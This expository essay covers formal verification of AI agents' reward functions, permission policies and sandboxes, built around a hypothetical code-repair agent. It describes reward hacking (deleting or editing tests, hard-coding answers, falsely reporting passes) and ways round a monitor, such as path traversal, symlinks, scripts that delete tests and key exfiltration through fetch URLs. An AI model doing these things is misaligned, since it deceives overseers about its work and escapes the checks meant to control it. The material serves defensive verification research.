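# Formal verification of reward, permission and sandbox specifications for AI systems

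## What is being specified, and what a proof assistant does

Formal verification means proving that a system has a precisely stated property, with a computer checking every step of the proof. Engineers have applied it to compilers, operating-system kernels and cryptographic libraries. It is rare elsewhere, which Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, attributes to the expert effort each of those projects took. Verification starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, written in a form a machine can reason about.

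An AI agent is a language model that acts on a computer through tools instead of only answering in text. Three sets of rules govern it: the reward function developers train the model on, the permission policy that determines which of its proposed actions go ahead, and the sandbox that limits what those actions can reach. Each can be written as a specification.

### The repair agent

Suppose a company runs an agent to fix a bug in a project in the directory /work. The agent can read a file, write a file, run a program and fetch something over the network. It earns a reward of 1 when the project's tests pass. It must not edit anything in /work/tests, because it could otherwise earn the reward by deleting a failing test. A file in /work holds a deployment key, a secret that lets its holder publish new versions of the software, and the agent must not send that key out. It may connect to only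 one machine, the package server packages.example, from which it downloads libraries.

These worries come from real behaviour. Yao describes coding agents that avoid or change tests, hardcode expected answers or pretend that tests have passed, and agents that have accidentally exposed sensitive information.

### Reward function, permission policy, sandbox

The mathematics of reward comes from reinforcement learning, the kind of training that adjusts a model so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. At step t the agent's surroundings are in a state s_t. For the repair agent that means the contents of every file and the result of the latest test run. The agent takes an action a_t, and the surroundings move to a new state s_(t+1), possibly with some randomness. A reward function R assigns a number to the step, r_t = R(s_t, a_t, s_(t+1)). Training aims to raise the discounted return

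G = r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + γ³·r_3 + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. Let the repair agent's session end as soon as the tests pass, so that only the last step carries reward. With γ = 0.99, an honest fix that succeeds on the 20th action has a return of 0.99¹⁹, about 0.83. Deleting the failing test and passing on the third action has a return of 0.98.

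The people who train the model write the reward function. The training program uses it to compute a reward and adjusts the model accordingly, which gives the model a tendency to act in certain ways but doesn't block any action. The reward function is usually no longer running by the time the agent works on a customer's project.

A permission policy takes a proposed action, plus any context the policy's author makes available, and returns a decision to permit or forbid it. (In reinforcement learning, "policy" instead means the agent's learned way of choosing actions.) Whoever deploys the agent, typically an administrator or a security team, writes the permission policy. A component called a reference monitor checks every proposed action before it takes effect and allows only those the policy permits.

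A sandbox restricts what running code can access, for example which directories it can open and which network addresses it can contact. Platform engineers write its configuration, and an operating-system kernel, a virtual machine or a language runtime enforces it. When the repair agent asks to run the test suite, the policy permits that single action, but the test suite is a program too. It may open files and connections that the agent never proposed and the monitor does not observe, so only the sandbox can stop them.

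### Giving the rules an exact meaning

An administrator could write a policy in English, such as "The agent may change files in /work but not the tests." It is unclear whether this lets the agent create a new file next to the existing tests, so two programmers could implement the policy differently and both be right. A formal semantics removes this ambiguity by defining mathematically what every expression in a language means.

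Here is a policy language with three constructs:

```
p  ::=  allow  |  deny  |  if c then p1 else p2
```

The letter c stands for a condition, a yes-or-no test on the action, such as "this is a write to a path inside /work/tests". Write `p, a ⇓ d` for "policy p, applied to action a, evaluates to decision d". Four rules then fix the meaning of every policy anyone can write in the language:

```
(Allow)   allow, a ⇓ permit
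(Deny)    deny, a ⇓ forbid
(True)    if c holds of a  and  p1, a ⇓ d,  then  (if c then p1 else p2), a ⇓ d
(False)   if c fails for a and  p2, a ⇓ d,  then  (if c then p1 else p2), a ⇓ d
```

For any policy and any action exactly one rule applies, so every action gets exactly one decision. A first attempt at a policy for the repair agent, P from here on, looks like this:

```
if write inside /work/tests     then deny   else
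if write inside /work           then allow  else
if read inside /work            then allow  else
if run inside /work             then allow  else
if fetch from packages.example  then allow  else
deny
```

For a write to /work/src/date.py, the first condition fails, so evaluation continues with the rest of the policy under rule False. The second condition holds, so rule True selects `allow`, and rule Allow gives permit. For a write to /work/tests/test_date.py, the first condition holds and the decision is forbid. This also settles the question about new test files, since creating a file is a write and is therefore forbidden there. Swapping the first two lines would make the tests writable, because they are also inside /work.

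P does not yet protect the deployment key. It permits an agent to read the file that holds the key and to fetch from the package server, so the agent can send the key out by putting it in the address it fetches.

In Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, the definition takes a few lines, with `true` standing for permit:

```
inductive Policy where
  | allow
  | deny
  | cond (c : Action → Bool) (p q : Policy)

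def eval : Policy → Action → Bool
  | .allow,      _ => true
  | .deny,       _ => false
  | .cond c p q, a => if c a then eval p a else eval q a
```

### An invariant over every sequence of actions

The policy checks one action at a time, but the administrator cares about whole sessions. The files in /work/tests should be the same at the end of a session as at the start, whatever the agent tries and in whatever order. A property that is true at the start and stays true after every step is called an invariant, and proving one requires a model of the steps.

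Let F be a function from paths to file contents, and F₀ the files at the start. One step of the monitored system is

```
step(F, a)  =  F with contents v at path q,   if a is "write v to q" and P, a ⇓ permit
step(F, a)  =  F                              otherwise
```

and a session applies the steps one after another:

```
exec(F, [])         =  F
exec(F, a :: rest)  =  exec(step(F, a), rest)
```

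where `[]` is the empty sequence and `a :: rest` is the action a followed by the sequence rest. Let I(F) mean that F(q) = F₀(q) for every path q inside /work/tests. The theorem is that, for every F and every finite sequence of actions, if I(F) holds then I holds of the files after the session.

The proof is by induction on the sequence. If the sequence is empty, exec returns F, and I(F) holds by assumption. Otherwise the sequence is an action a followed by a shorter sequence, rest. The induction hypothesis is that the theorem holds for rest from any starting files that satisfy I, so the proof only has to show that a preserves I.

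- If a is a read, a run or a fetch, step leaves F as it was.
- If a writes inside /work/tests, the first condition in P holds, rules True and Deny give forbid, and F again stays as it was.
- If a writes to some path q elsewhere, F changes at q or not at all, and q is not inside /work/tests.

So I(step(F, a)) holds in each case, and applying the induction hypothesis to step(F, a) and rest finishes the proof. Since I(F₀) is trivially true, the tests survive any session that starts from F₀. The argument covers infinitely many sequences, including ones far longer than any test campaign could run, regardless of how the agent picks its actions.

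The model's step function leaves the files unchanged when the action is a run, but a real test suite can write files. The definition is therefore accurate only if every write by a program that the agent starts goes through the monitor as a write action, or if the sandbox makes /work/tests read-only for such programs.

### What the kernel checks

A reader can check a proof of that size by eye. Proofs about full languages have many cases, most of them dull, and readers skip some when they get tired. A proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle checks every case mechanically.

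Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, how Lean represents and checks proofs. Every proposition is a type, as in programming, and a proof of it is a term of that type. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof of "for every sequence, I holds afterwards" is a function that takes a sequence and returns a proof that I holds after that sequence. A proof by induction corresponds to a recursive function. Lean checks a proof by checking that the term has the stated type.

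People rarely write such terms by hand. Instead, they write tactics, short commands that search for a term, and the kernel, a small program at the core of the system, checks the result. According to the Lean reference manual, the kernel only checks terms, so a bug in a tactic cannot make the system unsound. Freer and Subramanian put the main kernel at about 8,000 lines of C++ and list independently written checkers, one of them in Rust, that can recheck the same proof. Letting a language model look for proofs is also reasonable, since the kernel rejects a bad proof no matter who or what produced it.

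For the theorem about /work/tests, the kernel confirms that the proof covers both the empty and the non-empty sequence, that it uses the induction hypothesis only for the shorter sequence, and that each claim of the form "P forbids this" follows from the definition of `eval`. An author who forgets the writes outside /work/tests cannot produce a complete proof term. Lean's placeholder `sorry` can fill a gap so that work can continue, but the command `#print axioms` lists it among the assumptions of any theorem that depends on it. For proofs from people with a reason to cheat, the Lean manual recommends writing the theorem statement separately in a trusted environment. A tool named comparator then checks that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement.

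### Proof assistants and solvers

An SMT solver, such as Z3 or cvc5, takes a logical formula and searches for values that satisfy it, so the user doesn't have to write a proof. To check the repair agent's policy, the user queries the solver for a write inside /work/tests that P permits. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", which means that no such write exists. If the first two lines of the policy are swapped, the same query returns a specific write that the swapped policy permits, such as one to /work/tests/test_date.py. This counterexample is often more useful to an administrator than a failed proof attempt, which may only mean that the person couldn't find a proof.

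Outside certain fragments of logic, a solver may return "unknown" or run until someone stops it. Wassell, Armstrong and colleagues, in *Mechanised Metatheory for the Sail ISA Specification Language*, describe a language whose type checker avoids this by giving Z3 only problems in quantifier-free linear arithmetic with algebraic datatypes, a fragment that Z3 can always decide.

Sequences of unbounded length are also difficult, because a solver does not normally produce an induction by itself. Usually a person supplies the invariant I, and the solver searches for files F and an action a such that I(F) is true and I(step(F, a)) is false. If there are none, the inductive step holds. Dafny, F* and Verus, which Yao contrasts with the kernel-based tools, work in roughly this way. The programmer writes specifications and invariants into the code, and the solver proves the resulting obligations.

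The two kinds of tool also differ in what a user has to trust. A user who relies on a Lean theorem has to trust the small kernel that checks its proof. A solver is a much larger program, and a user has to trust all of it when it reports "unsatisfiable", unless it also outputs a proof that a separate checker can verify.

### Where the tools come from

The kernel design goes back to LCF, a system built at Stanford and then developed at Edinburgh. People who define programming languages originated the practice of writing evaluation rules and proving theorems about them, and they long did this on paper. In *SpecTec has been adopted*, Rossberg (2025) names *The Definition of Standard ML* of 1990 as the first comprehensive formal definition of a general-purpose language of realistic size. He adds that most language standards still pair a grammar with prose.

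Pierce, Sewell and colleagues, in *It is Time to Mechanize Programming Language Metatheory*, called handwritten proofs about programming languages "straightforward, long, and tedious, with just a few interesting cases", and warned that one overlooked case can invalidate a lot of work. Their remedy was the POPLmark challenge of 2005, a set of benchmark problems about one mid-sized language. They chose features that are hard to formalise, above all variable binding, and invited users of every proof assistant to try. The original paper, *Mechanized Metatheory for the Masses*, by Aydemir, Bohannon and colleagues, asked how soon every programming-languages paper would come with machine-checked proofs. Many groups submitted solutions, but work on the problems has since died down, according to the POPLmark project page.

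Testing a specification with PLT Redex takes less work than a full proof. The user writes a grammar and evaluation rules, runs examples, and has the tool generate random programs to search for a counterexample to a claim. In *Run Your Research*, Klein, Clements and colleagues (2012) tried this on nine papers by other researchers from the 2009 International Conference on Functional Programming, chosen because they looked suitable for Redex. They encoded each paper's definitions and turned its claims into properties that the tool could test. The models averaged 1,233 lines of code, 66 tests and about four properties.

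All nine papers contained mistakes, which their authors confirmed. In five papers, an explicitly claimed theorem was false as stated. Klein and colleagues could repair three of the five and found no fix for the other two in a modest amount of time. One of the false theorems was a safety guarantee for a system that reuses stored results of earlier computations, and it failed to exclude a table of stored results that was already wrong. The error in another paper arose when a definition that a proof assistant had accepted was copied by hand into nearly three pages of figures.

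The nine papers were hand-picked, so they do not give an error rate for the field, and none of the mistakes overturned a paper's main contribution. Still, the specialists who wrote these definitions and the others who reviewed them had missed the mistakes. The team estimated that encoding and testing a model took less time than understanding the paper.

The same team compared a Redex model of one feature of the Racket language with Racket itself on random programs. They found five errors in the model and four in Racket, which had been in production use for years. One early batch of 10,000 programs never exercised 20 of the model's 30 rules, so the team had to steer the generator towards those rules to get these results.

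Later projects applied the approach to the definitions that industry relies on. *ISA Semantics for ARMv8-A, RISC-V, and CHERI-MIPS* (Armstrong, Bauereiss and colleagues, 2019) defines what a processor's instructions do in Sail, a language built for the purpose. Arm's own manual ran to 6,300 pages at the time. The public Sail version is about 23,000 lines, translated automatically from Arm's internal definitions, and a fuller private version could boot Linux. Tools use the same Sail source to generate both an emulator for running tests and definitions for proof assistants. The models had gaps, including Arm's 32-bit instructions and most concurrent behaviour. RISC-V International, which maintains the open RISC-V architecture, has since adopted the Sail model as its *Formal Specification of the RISC-V ISA*, with output for Isabelle, Rocq and Lean. Wassell and colleagues also redid the proofs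 about Sail's own core in Isabelle, and found a shortcoming in their earlier paper proofs.

WebAssembly, a portable code format that all major browsers run, has had a formal definition in its official standard from the beginning. In March 2025 its community group voted to adopt SpecTec, a language in which authors write each rule once and generate from it the text of the standard, a runnable interpreter and Rocq definitions. *Bringing the WebAssembly standard up to speed with SpecTec* (2024) reports that the tool found ten errors in five proposals that were ready for the next version. Version 3.0, which WebAssembly (2025) announced in September, is the first edition produced this way. However, Rossberg wrote in March 2025 that the generated Rocq definitions could so far support the safety proof only for the 1.0 subset.

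### Why the method carries over to agents

An agent's rules are written in small languages, each with an evaluator. A permission policy evaluates to a decision, a sandbox configuration to the set of operations that succeed, and a reward function to a number. Each has a syntax and rules that give the syntax a meaning, so the techniques for programming languages apply directly, and are often easier to apply. The three-construct language above has no variables to bind, which avoids the difficulty POPLmark singled out, and no loops, so evaluation always finishes. Production policy languages are larger but of the same kind. Cedar, from Amazon Web Services, has an executable definition in Lean. The techniques fit reward functions least well, because the evaluator is easy to define but the property people care about is how the trained agent will behave.

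### A proof and what somebody meant

A proof relates a model to a specification, but no kernel can check whether either of them matches what somebody wanted. Klein and colleagues mention two POPLmark solutions whose machine-checked safety proofs were valid, but for a language that evaluates function arguments in a different order from the one the challenge had specified.

Freer and Subramanian warn about this risk in their notes, which also seem to contain an accidental example of it. To illustrate authorization, they define a function that combines a list of allow and deny decisions, and they prove that a single deny anywhere in the list makes the result deny. As printed, the function skips every allow and returns deny when it reaches the empty list, so a list containing only allows also results in deny. The theorem is true and Lean accepts it, but the function denies everything. Testing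 it on a list with a single allow would have exposed the mistake.

The theorem about the repair agent has the same problem. Its model has no symbolic links, so if /work/notes is a link to a file in /work/tests, a permitted write to /work/notes changes a test on the real machine while the theorem remains true of the model. Even on a machine that matches the model, the agent can leave every test unchanged and rewrite /work/src/date.py to hard-code the answers the tests check for, which satisfies the invariant and gets a reward of 1 without fixing the bug.

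## How to represent a learned model in a proof

The proof that the repair agent never changes its tests holds for every sequence of actions, so it doesn't refer to the language model. For most software, a verifier can prove more by using a specification of what a component should return for each input. Nobody can write such a specification for a language model, because its behaviour is learned in training and encoded in billions of numerical weights.

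There are four ways to handle a learned model in a proof. An engineer can assume the model may return any output and prove that the software around it is safe regardless. An engineer can also try to prove a property of the network itself, or run it many times and bound how often it fails. For systems that act on the physical world, an engineer can prove safety relative to a mathematical model of the environment, then check at run time that the environment still matches it.

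### Letting the model return any action

Verification languages have a standard device for unknown values, called havoc: the verifier accepts a claim about the value only if the claim holds for everything the value's type allows. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, apply it to AI agents. They verify the agentic framework, the ordinary software that receives a model's output and calls the tools. In Dafny, the model becomes a method with a return type and no body. For the repair agent it would look like this:

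```
datatype Action =
    Read(path: string)
  | Write(path: string, text: string)
  | Run(path: string)
  | Fetch(url: string)

method {:extern} NextAction(s: State) returns (a: Action)
```

A more capable model, or one that an attacker has taken over, still returns a value of type `Action`, so a proof that covers all such values covers those models too.

Moon and Varshney describe the framework as a labelled transition system with a set of states S, a set of actions A, a set of boundary events E, an initial state s⁰ and a step relation. A boundary event is the formal model's representation of an effect on the outside world, such as a file write. The notation `s —a/e→ s′` means that action a in state s can produce event e and lead to state s′. Every action must allow at least one step from every state, and a refused action produces a special no-effect event. A trace is a run of the system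 from s⁰, and the havoc traces are the runs for every possible sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, …

The safety policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on single steps. For the repair agent, Π could be true unless e is a write to a path inside /work/tests. Π can also depend on the state, so it can express limits such as a maximum number of steps.

The proof uses two transition systems with the same actions. T_M is an abstract model, small enough for a person to read, with policy Π_M. T_I is a model of what the framework's code does, with policy Π_I. To connect them, the engineer supplies a relation R between their states and a relation Q between their events, and proves three conditions:

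```
(R1)  R(s_M⁰, s_I⁰)
(R2)  if R(s_M, s_I) and s_I —a/e_I→ s_I′, there are e_M and s_M′ with
      s_M —a/e_M→ s_M′  and  R(s_M′, s_I′)  and  Q(e_M, e_I)
(R3)  for every pair of steps matched in this way,
      Π_M(s_M, a, e_M, s_M′)  implies  Π_I(s_I, a, e_I, s_I′)
```

This is boundary-event refinement. R2 is the most important condition, and the repair agent shows what it can catch. Suppose the abstract model resolves every ".." in a path before it applies the policy P, but the framework's code only refuses writes whose path starts with the text "/work/tests/". The learned model then returns a write to /work/src/../tests/test_date.py. The code allows the write and emits a write event, because the path starts with "/work/src". The abstract model resolves the path, finds that P forbids the write and emits the no-effect event. If Q relates writes only to writes, the code's step has no matching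 abstract step, so R2 is false and Dafny rejects the proof. To fix this, the programmer has to make the code resolve the path before checking it.

The soundness theorem has two premises. The abstract model must satisfy Π_M at every step of every havoc trace, and T_I must refine T_M. Then every trace of T_I satisfies Π_I at every step, for any oracle, where an oracle is any function that picks the next action from the history so far. (For a model that samples its output at random, fix the outcome of the random draws and the same argument applies.)

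To prove it, take any oracle, however it chooses its actions, and any trace of T_I that it can produce. R1 relates the initial states. R2 then matches the first concrete step with an abstract step that has the same action and ends in a related state, so R2 applies again to the second step, and so on. This builds a trace of T_M with exactly the oracle's actions. Havoc traces include every choice of actions, so this trace is one of them, and Π_M holds at each of its steps. R3 then gives Π_I at each concrete step.

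So far this has worked at a small scale. Moon and Varshney verified PocketFlow, which its developer describes as a 100-line framework, with four kinds of action. Their policy allows reads only under a workspace directory, allows only listed tools and limits the number of steps. They tried two example workflows. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. To their knowledge, this is the first deductive verification of an agentic framework. They leave larger frameworks such as LangChain to future work.

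The theorem about file reads requires each recorded path to satisfy `StartsWith(path, workspace_root)`. If that function compares text, as its name suggests, the path `/work/../etc/passwd` passes when the root is `/work`. In that case, reads stay inside the workspace only if other code resolves paths first.

### The assumption about effects, and what a shell does to it

The theorem is about events in a formal model. To conclude anything about a real machine, Moon and Varshney assume effect exclusivity: every externally visible effect available to the agent passes through the typed interface and appears in the formal model as a boundary event. A kernel bug or a direct Python call that bypasses the framework breaks this assumption. The trusted base also includes the policy Π_I, the relations R and Q, Dafny and its compiler, and the code that turns the learned model's raw text into an `Action`.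 The learned model, its prompt and its training do not have to be trusted.

Suppose an administrator gives the repair agent one more action, `Shell(command: string)`. The corresponding event is "a shell started with this text", which Π must permit or forbid. Forbidding every shell command makes the action pointless. If Π permits them all, Dafny still accepts the theorem, but `rm -r /work/tests` is now a single permitted event, and the deletion itself is not an event. Inspecting the text doesn't help much, because a command can download a script or assemble its next command while running. Moon and Varshney write that such an action "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive", meaning that the agent is only as safe as the shell.

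P has this hole even without a shell action, because it lets the agent write a program to /work/src/clean.py that deletes the tests, and then run it. Replacing `Run` with an action `RunTests` that takes no arguments doesn't close the hole, because the test suite imports the code it tests, some of which the agent wrote. If a sandbox makes /work/tests read-only and blocks the network, effect exclusivity is plausible again for writes to the tests and network access, as an assumption about the sandbox.

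One could instead try to prove effect exclusivity, at least for programs in a suitable language. *Modularizing Reasoning about AI Capabilities via Abstract Dijkstra Monads*, by Omar, Ferris and Madhavapeddy, proposes a system called Bastion in which the agent must write its commands as values of an abstract type `Cmd`. The type's implementation is hidden, so the agent can only build a `Cmd` by combining operations that the policy provides, such as reading a file in one of the listed directories. The planned proofs would show that there is no other way to cause an effect. Bastion was a planned prototype, described in a talk proposal, and it would not cover the repair agent's existing test suite, which is not written in that language.

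### What a monitor can enforce

A perfect boundary would still leave some requirements out of reach. Schneider worked out the limits in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), for monitors that watch a single run of a system and stop it when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor knows only what has happened so far in this run. It can therefore enforce a property only if every violation becomes definite at some point:

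```
if a run σ violates the property, then σ has a finite beginning τ
such that every continuation of τ violates the property
```

Properties of this form are called safety properties, in a narrower sense of "safety" than the everyday one. "The agent never writes to the tests" is a safety property, because a single write violates it whatever the agent does afterwards. "The agent eventually runs the tests" is not, because the agent could still run them later in any unfinished session. Adding a deadline of 50 actions would make it a safety property, although at the deadline the monitor could only stop the session, not make the agent run the tests. Moon and Varshney's policies are always safety properties, because Π applies to one step at a time and a violation is complete at the step where it occurs.

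What the agent sends out must not depend on the deployment key. A monitor can't check this because it observes only one run, and the check requires two. Suppose the key is 7f3a and the agent fetches packages.example/date?v=7f3a. This may be a leak, or 7f3a may happen to be the version the agent needs. We can find out by rerunning the session with the key changed to 91bc and everything else the same. If the agent now requests v=91bc, it was sending the key. Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2010) introduced the term "hyperproperty" for requirements on sets of runs, such as this one.

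A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule by refusing every fetch after the agent has read the key file. No request in that session can then depend on the key, provided that the agent could learn the key only from that file. This rule is a safety property of single runs. It also blocks harmless downloads, so an agent that reads the key file early in the session cannot install a library afterwards.

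The monitor cannot check truthfulness, for a more basic reason. Suppose the agent ends its session with the message "I fixed the date bug." The monitor receives this as an action with a string argument. Whether the message is true depends on what it means, and Π is defined only over actions, events and states. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, non-deception and non-manipulation for this reason. An interface designer can sometimes make a particular claim checkable. With an action `Report(passed: bool)`, the framework could compare the flag with the last test result it recorded and refuse a false report. But this works only for claims that somebody anticipated and gave a type, and a free-text field next to the flag can still contain false claims.

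### Comparing reality with a model of the environment

No list of permitted acceleration commands will keep a self-driving car's controller from causing a crash, because the same command can be safe or fatal depending on where the other cars are. A safety proof must therefore also model the physics. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that mix programs with differential equations, and *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes its logic and the runtime checks built on it. In this logic, the formula [α]φ means that φ is true after every possible run of the system α.

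*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) gives a toy example. A car starts at position p > 0 and must keep p positive. Its controller sets the velocity v directly and runs at least once every T seconds.

```
ctrl   =  v := *;  ?(p + T·v > 0)
plant  =  t := 0;  { p′ = v,  t′ = 1  &  t ≤ T }

T > 0  ∧  p > 0   →   [(ctrl; plant)*]  p > 0
```

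The assignment `v := *` is havoc again and can pick any velocity. The test after it discards velocities that fail the condition. In `plant`, the position changes at rate v for at most T seconds. The star on the loop means that it may repeat any number of times. The proof is an induction with the invariant p > 0. After t seconds the car is at p + t·v. If v is zero or positive, this is at least p. If v is negative, it is at least p + T·v, which is positive because v passed the test.

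A technique named ModelPlex derives a check from the verified model, in this case

```
p⁺ = p   ∧   p + T·v⁺ > 0   ∧   t⁺ = 0
```

where the superscript marks values after the controller has run. The real controller can be a neural network that nobody understands. With p = 10 metres and T = 0.5 seconds, the check accepts any velocity above −20 metres per second. If the network asks for −25, a simple fallback controller takes over and, for example, stops the car.

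So far this is the unconstrained model plus a monitor. ModelPlex adds a second check, on the environment. In the toy example, this check would test whether the measured position is close to what p′ = v predicts. Platzer gives the example of a bouncing ball whose model assumes that no energy is lost at each bounce. The safety proof is correct, but any real ball fails the derived check because it loses energy. The controller check can stop a bad command before it takes effect, whereas the environment check can detect a mismatch only after it has happened.

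The repair agent's framework could do something similar. The model behind the theorem about /work/tests assumes that running a program leaves the files unchanged. The framework could compute a checksum of /work/tests before and after every run and, if the two differ, end the session and restore the tests from a copy. A check after the run would be too late to protect the deployment key, because nobody can take back a key once it has been sent.

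This approach has the longest record on real engineering problems. *Formal Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Theorem Proving* (2020) lists proofs about the European Train Control System, freeway traffic control and robotic vehicles, all done in KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X. Platzer adds ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Its decisions come from a large table, and writing it into the model would have taken about half a trillion cases, so the researchers proved a general symbolic result and compared the table with it separately. The soundness of KeYmaera X's proofs depends on a core of under 2,000 lines, although the prover calls Mathematica or Z3 for arithmetic. Another tool, VeriPhy, turns the checks into machine code through a chain of proofs.

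When the network ranks several actions, a fallback that overrides it discards the ranking. Prebet and colleagues instead have the system take the highest-ranked action that passes the check. Developers can also use the check during training. Platzer reports that this speeds up learning, because the check flags a bad action immediately instead of when the crash happens, but the trained system may come to rely on being corrected.

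Prebet and colleagues applied these tools to a benchmark in which a neural network drives on a highway. They proved that their controller never collides with another car in the same lane, for trips of any length, given bounds on reaction time, acceleration and braking. They then found that the benchmark's simulator did not match its written specification. Braking slows the car down in the specification, but in the simulator's default configuration "brake" lowers a target speed by one notch, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 gets a new target of 15 and accelerates. The team switched to a configuration with direct braking, but the simulator still differed from the model so much that the environment check would have disabled the safeguard in most situations. They therefore relaxed the check to test only whether the current state was in the region that the proof covers. These mismatches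 occurred even though the benchmark was made for formal methods and had one lane and simple mechanics.

### Proving something about the network

A verifier can also use the same formula to try to prove in advance that the network g satisfies p + T·g(p) > 0 for every p > 0, instead of checking each velocity as it arrives. If this succeeds, the car needs no monitor, which is useful where there is no obvious fallback. The proof still assumes that the model of the environment is right and that the deployed network computes the function the tool analysed.

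Prebet and colleagues attempted this for two highway networks, using a tool that either proves the property or lists every input region where it fails. Each network reads the positions and speeds of up to five cars and chooses between braking, idling and accelerating. Neither network was safe, and verification took 3.6 hours for the first and 1.9 hours for the second, which was meant as an improvement. In the team's simulations, the first had 538 crashes in the default setting and 3,593 in a setting with braking, while the second had 4,852 and 8,713 in the same settings. The results are useful because each crash is a concrete case to learn from, but they concern networks with three possible outputs.

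Language models are far beyond the reach of this kind of proof. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the testing library Hypothesis, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small model with a few billion parameters is much too large for the tools. He adds that treating its floating-point numbers as real numbers would simplify the problem but make the conclusions irrelevant to the actual program. The other difficulty is specifying what to prove. The highway proof has a formula for this, but there is no comparable formula for "does what the user meant" over all possible text.

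Max Tegmark suggests a way around the size problem in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. His group trained a network to add numbers, used an automated tool to extract the learned algorithm as Python code, and proved in Dafny that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly. The proof applies to the extracted program, which can replace the network. Tegmark calls addition a toy example, and people already knew its algorithm and specification.

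### Bounding how often it fails

A failure rate needs no access to the network's weights and no model of the environment. Suppose the repair agent completes n independent sessions without leaking the key. If it leaks with probability p per session, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound at 95 per cent confidence:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n

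After 3,000 sessions without a leak, the upper bound on the leak rate is one in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence. That is compatible with ten leaks over the next 10,000 sessions, and a single leak is enough to compromise a key. Establishing a bound also takes more data than people tend to expect. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that after a million miles without intervention, a self-driving car's failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. A car with exactly that failure rate would complete a million miles without failure about 37 per cent of the time, so "probably" here means about 63 per cent confidence. At 95 per cent confidence, the bound is three failures per million miles.

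Moon and Varshney cite three systems that produce bounds for language models. C³LLM computes confidence intervals for the risk of harmful replies in multi-turn conversations. BEAVER computes sound bounds on how much of a model's output satisfies a constraint, such as containing no personal information. It handles constraints whose violation can be detected from a prefix of the text. Lumos is a language for describing the distribution of prompts to test. Such methods can address what a model writes, which the containment theorem does not cover.

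The weakness of guarantees based on testing is that they assume future inputs come from the same distribution as the tested ones, whereas an attacker deliberately chooses unusual inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of release. They also cite work on backdoors that are cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger, which any number of ordinary test sessions could miss.

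### Guaranteed Safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that powerful AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee about their effects on the world, not just a safe boundary. The guarantee has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a sound bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

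"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades world models, specifications and verifiers by how much safety each would provide. World models range from level 0, where there is none, through learned black-box simulators and causal models audited by experts, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. Verifiers range from no guarantee to a proof short enough for a person to read. The containment theorem would rank high on the verifier scale and would need hardly any world model, since it assumes nothing about how the outside world responds. It would rank lower on the specification scale, because a rule about file paths is a hand-written specification of a limited property. The Guaranteed Safe AI programme aims at specifications about harm to people, which require a world model. One of its examples is a system that screens DNA sequences for synthesis and verifies that the risk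 of harmful applications stays below a set bound.

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such guarantees will not arrive in the near term. Proofs apply to systems of symbols, but physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules to reason from. His main example is the DNA screener. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one minimal cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has around 36 trillion cells. Even with perfect rules, someone would have to measure the starting conditions, and a multi-year project at Google had mapped only about a millionth of a human brain. Dickson doubts that AI will help soon enough because, although it has been good at finding proofs, he sees little evidence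 that it can supply the models. Even with a valid proof about a machine, a buyer still has to establish that the machine they received is the one the proof describes.

He also describes how engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain internal faults in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. One analysis he cites attributes about 20 per cent of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so perfect code would leave the other 80 per cent unchanged.

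Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would prefer that people spend the time listing specific threats and asking whether each is real.

Dalrymple and colleagues give several answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. A world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe over n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Where people are too complicated to predict, the model can allow a set of behaviours, as havoc does for the AI, and the proof must then cover all of them. The paper also argues that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans must predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. It adds that every approach to safety rests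 on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

The last of these answers seems right, but it supports modelling more than it supports the word "guarantee". The formula in the first answer is sound, but its results are discouraging over long periods. With ε at one in 1,000, it gives 98 per cent for 20 steps and 37 per cent for 1,000 steps. Somebody also has to justify the value of ε, presumably with the kind of empirical evidence that the programme wanted to improve on. The argument from capable AI is the weakest. An AI's predictions may be accurate but in a form that no verifier can use, and the paper concedes that accuracy and interpretability may conflict when the subject is human behaviour. A safety proof also has to bound every sequence of events, whereas a dangerous plan needs only one to go as predicted.

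Part of the dispute is about which proposal is being discussed. A commenter on Dickson's post replied that nobody needs to simulate a human body to build a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens, which is one of the modest examples in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Comparing a sequence with a list is a computation on symbols, and a proof about the synthesiser's software could cover it. The same paper also includes a broader screener that bounds the risk of harm. Dickson's objection does apply to that screener, since a list cannot exclude a pathogen that nobody has thought of.

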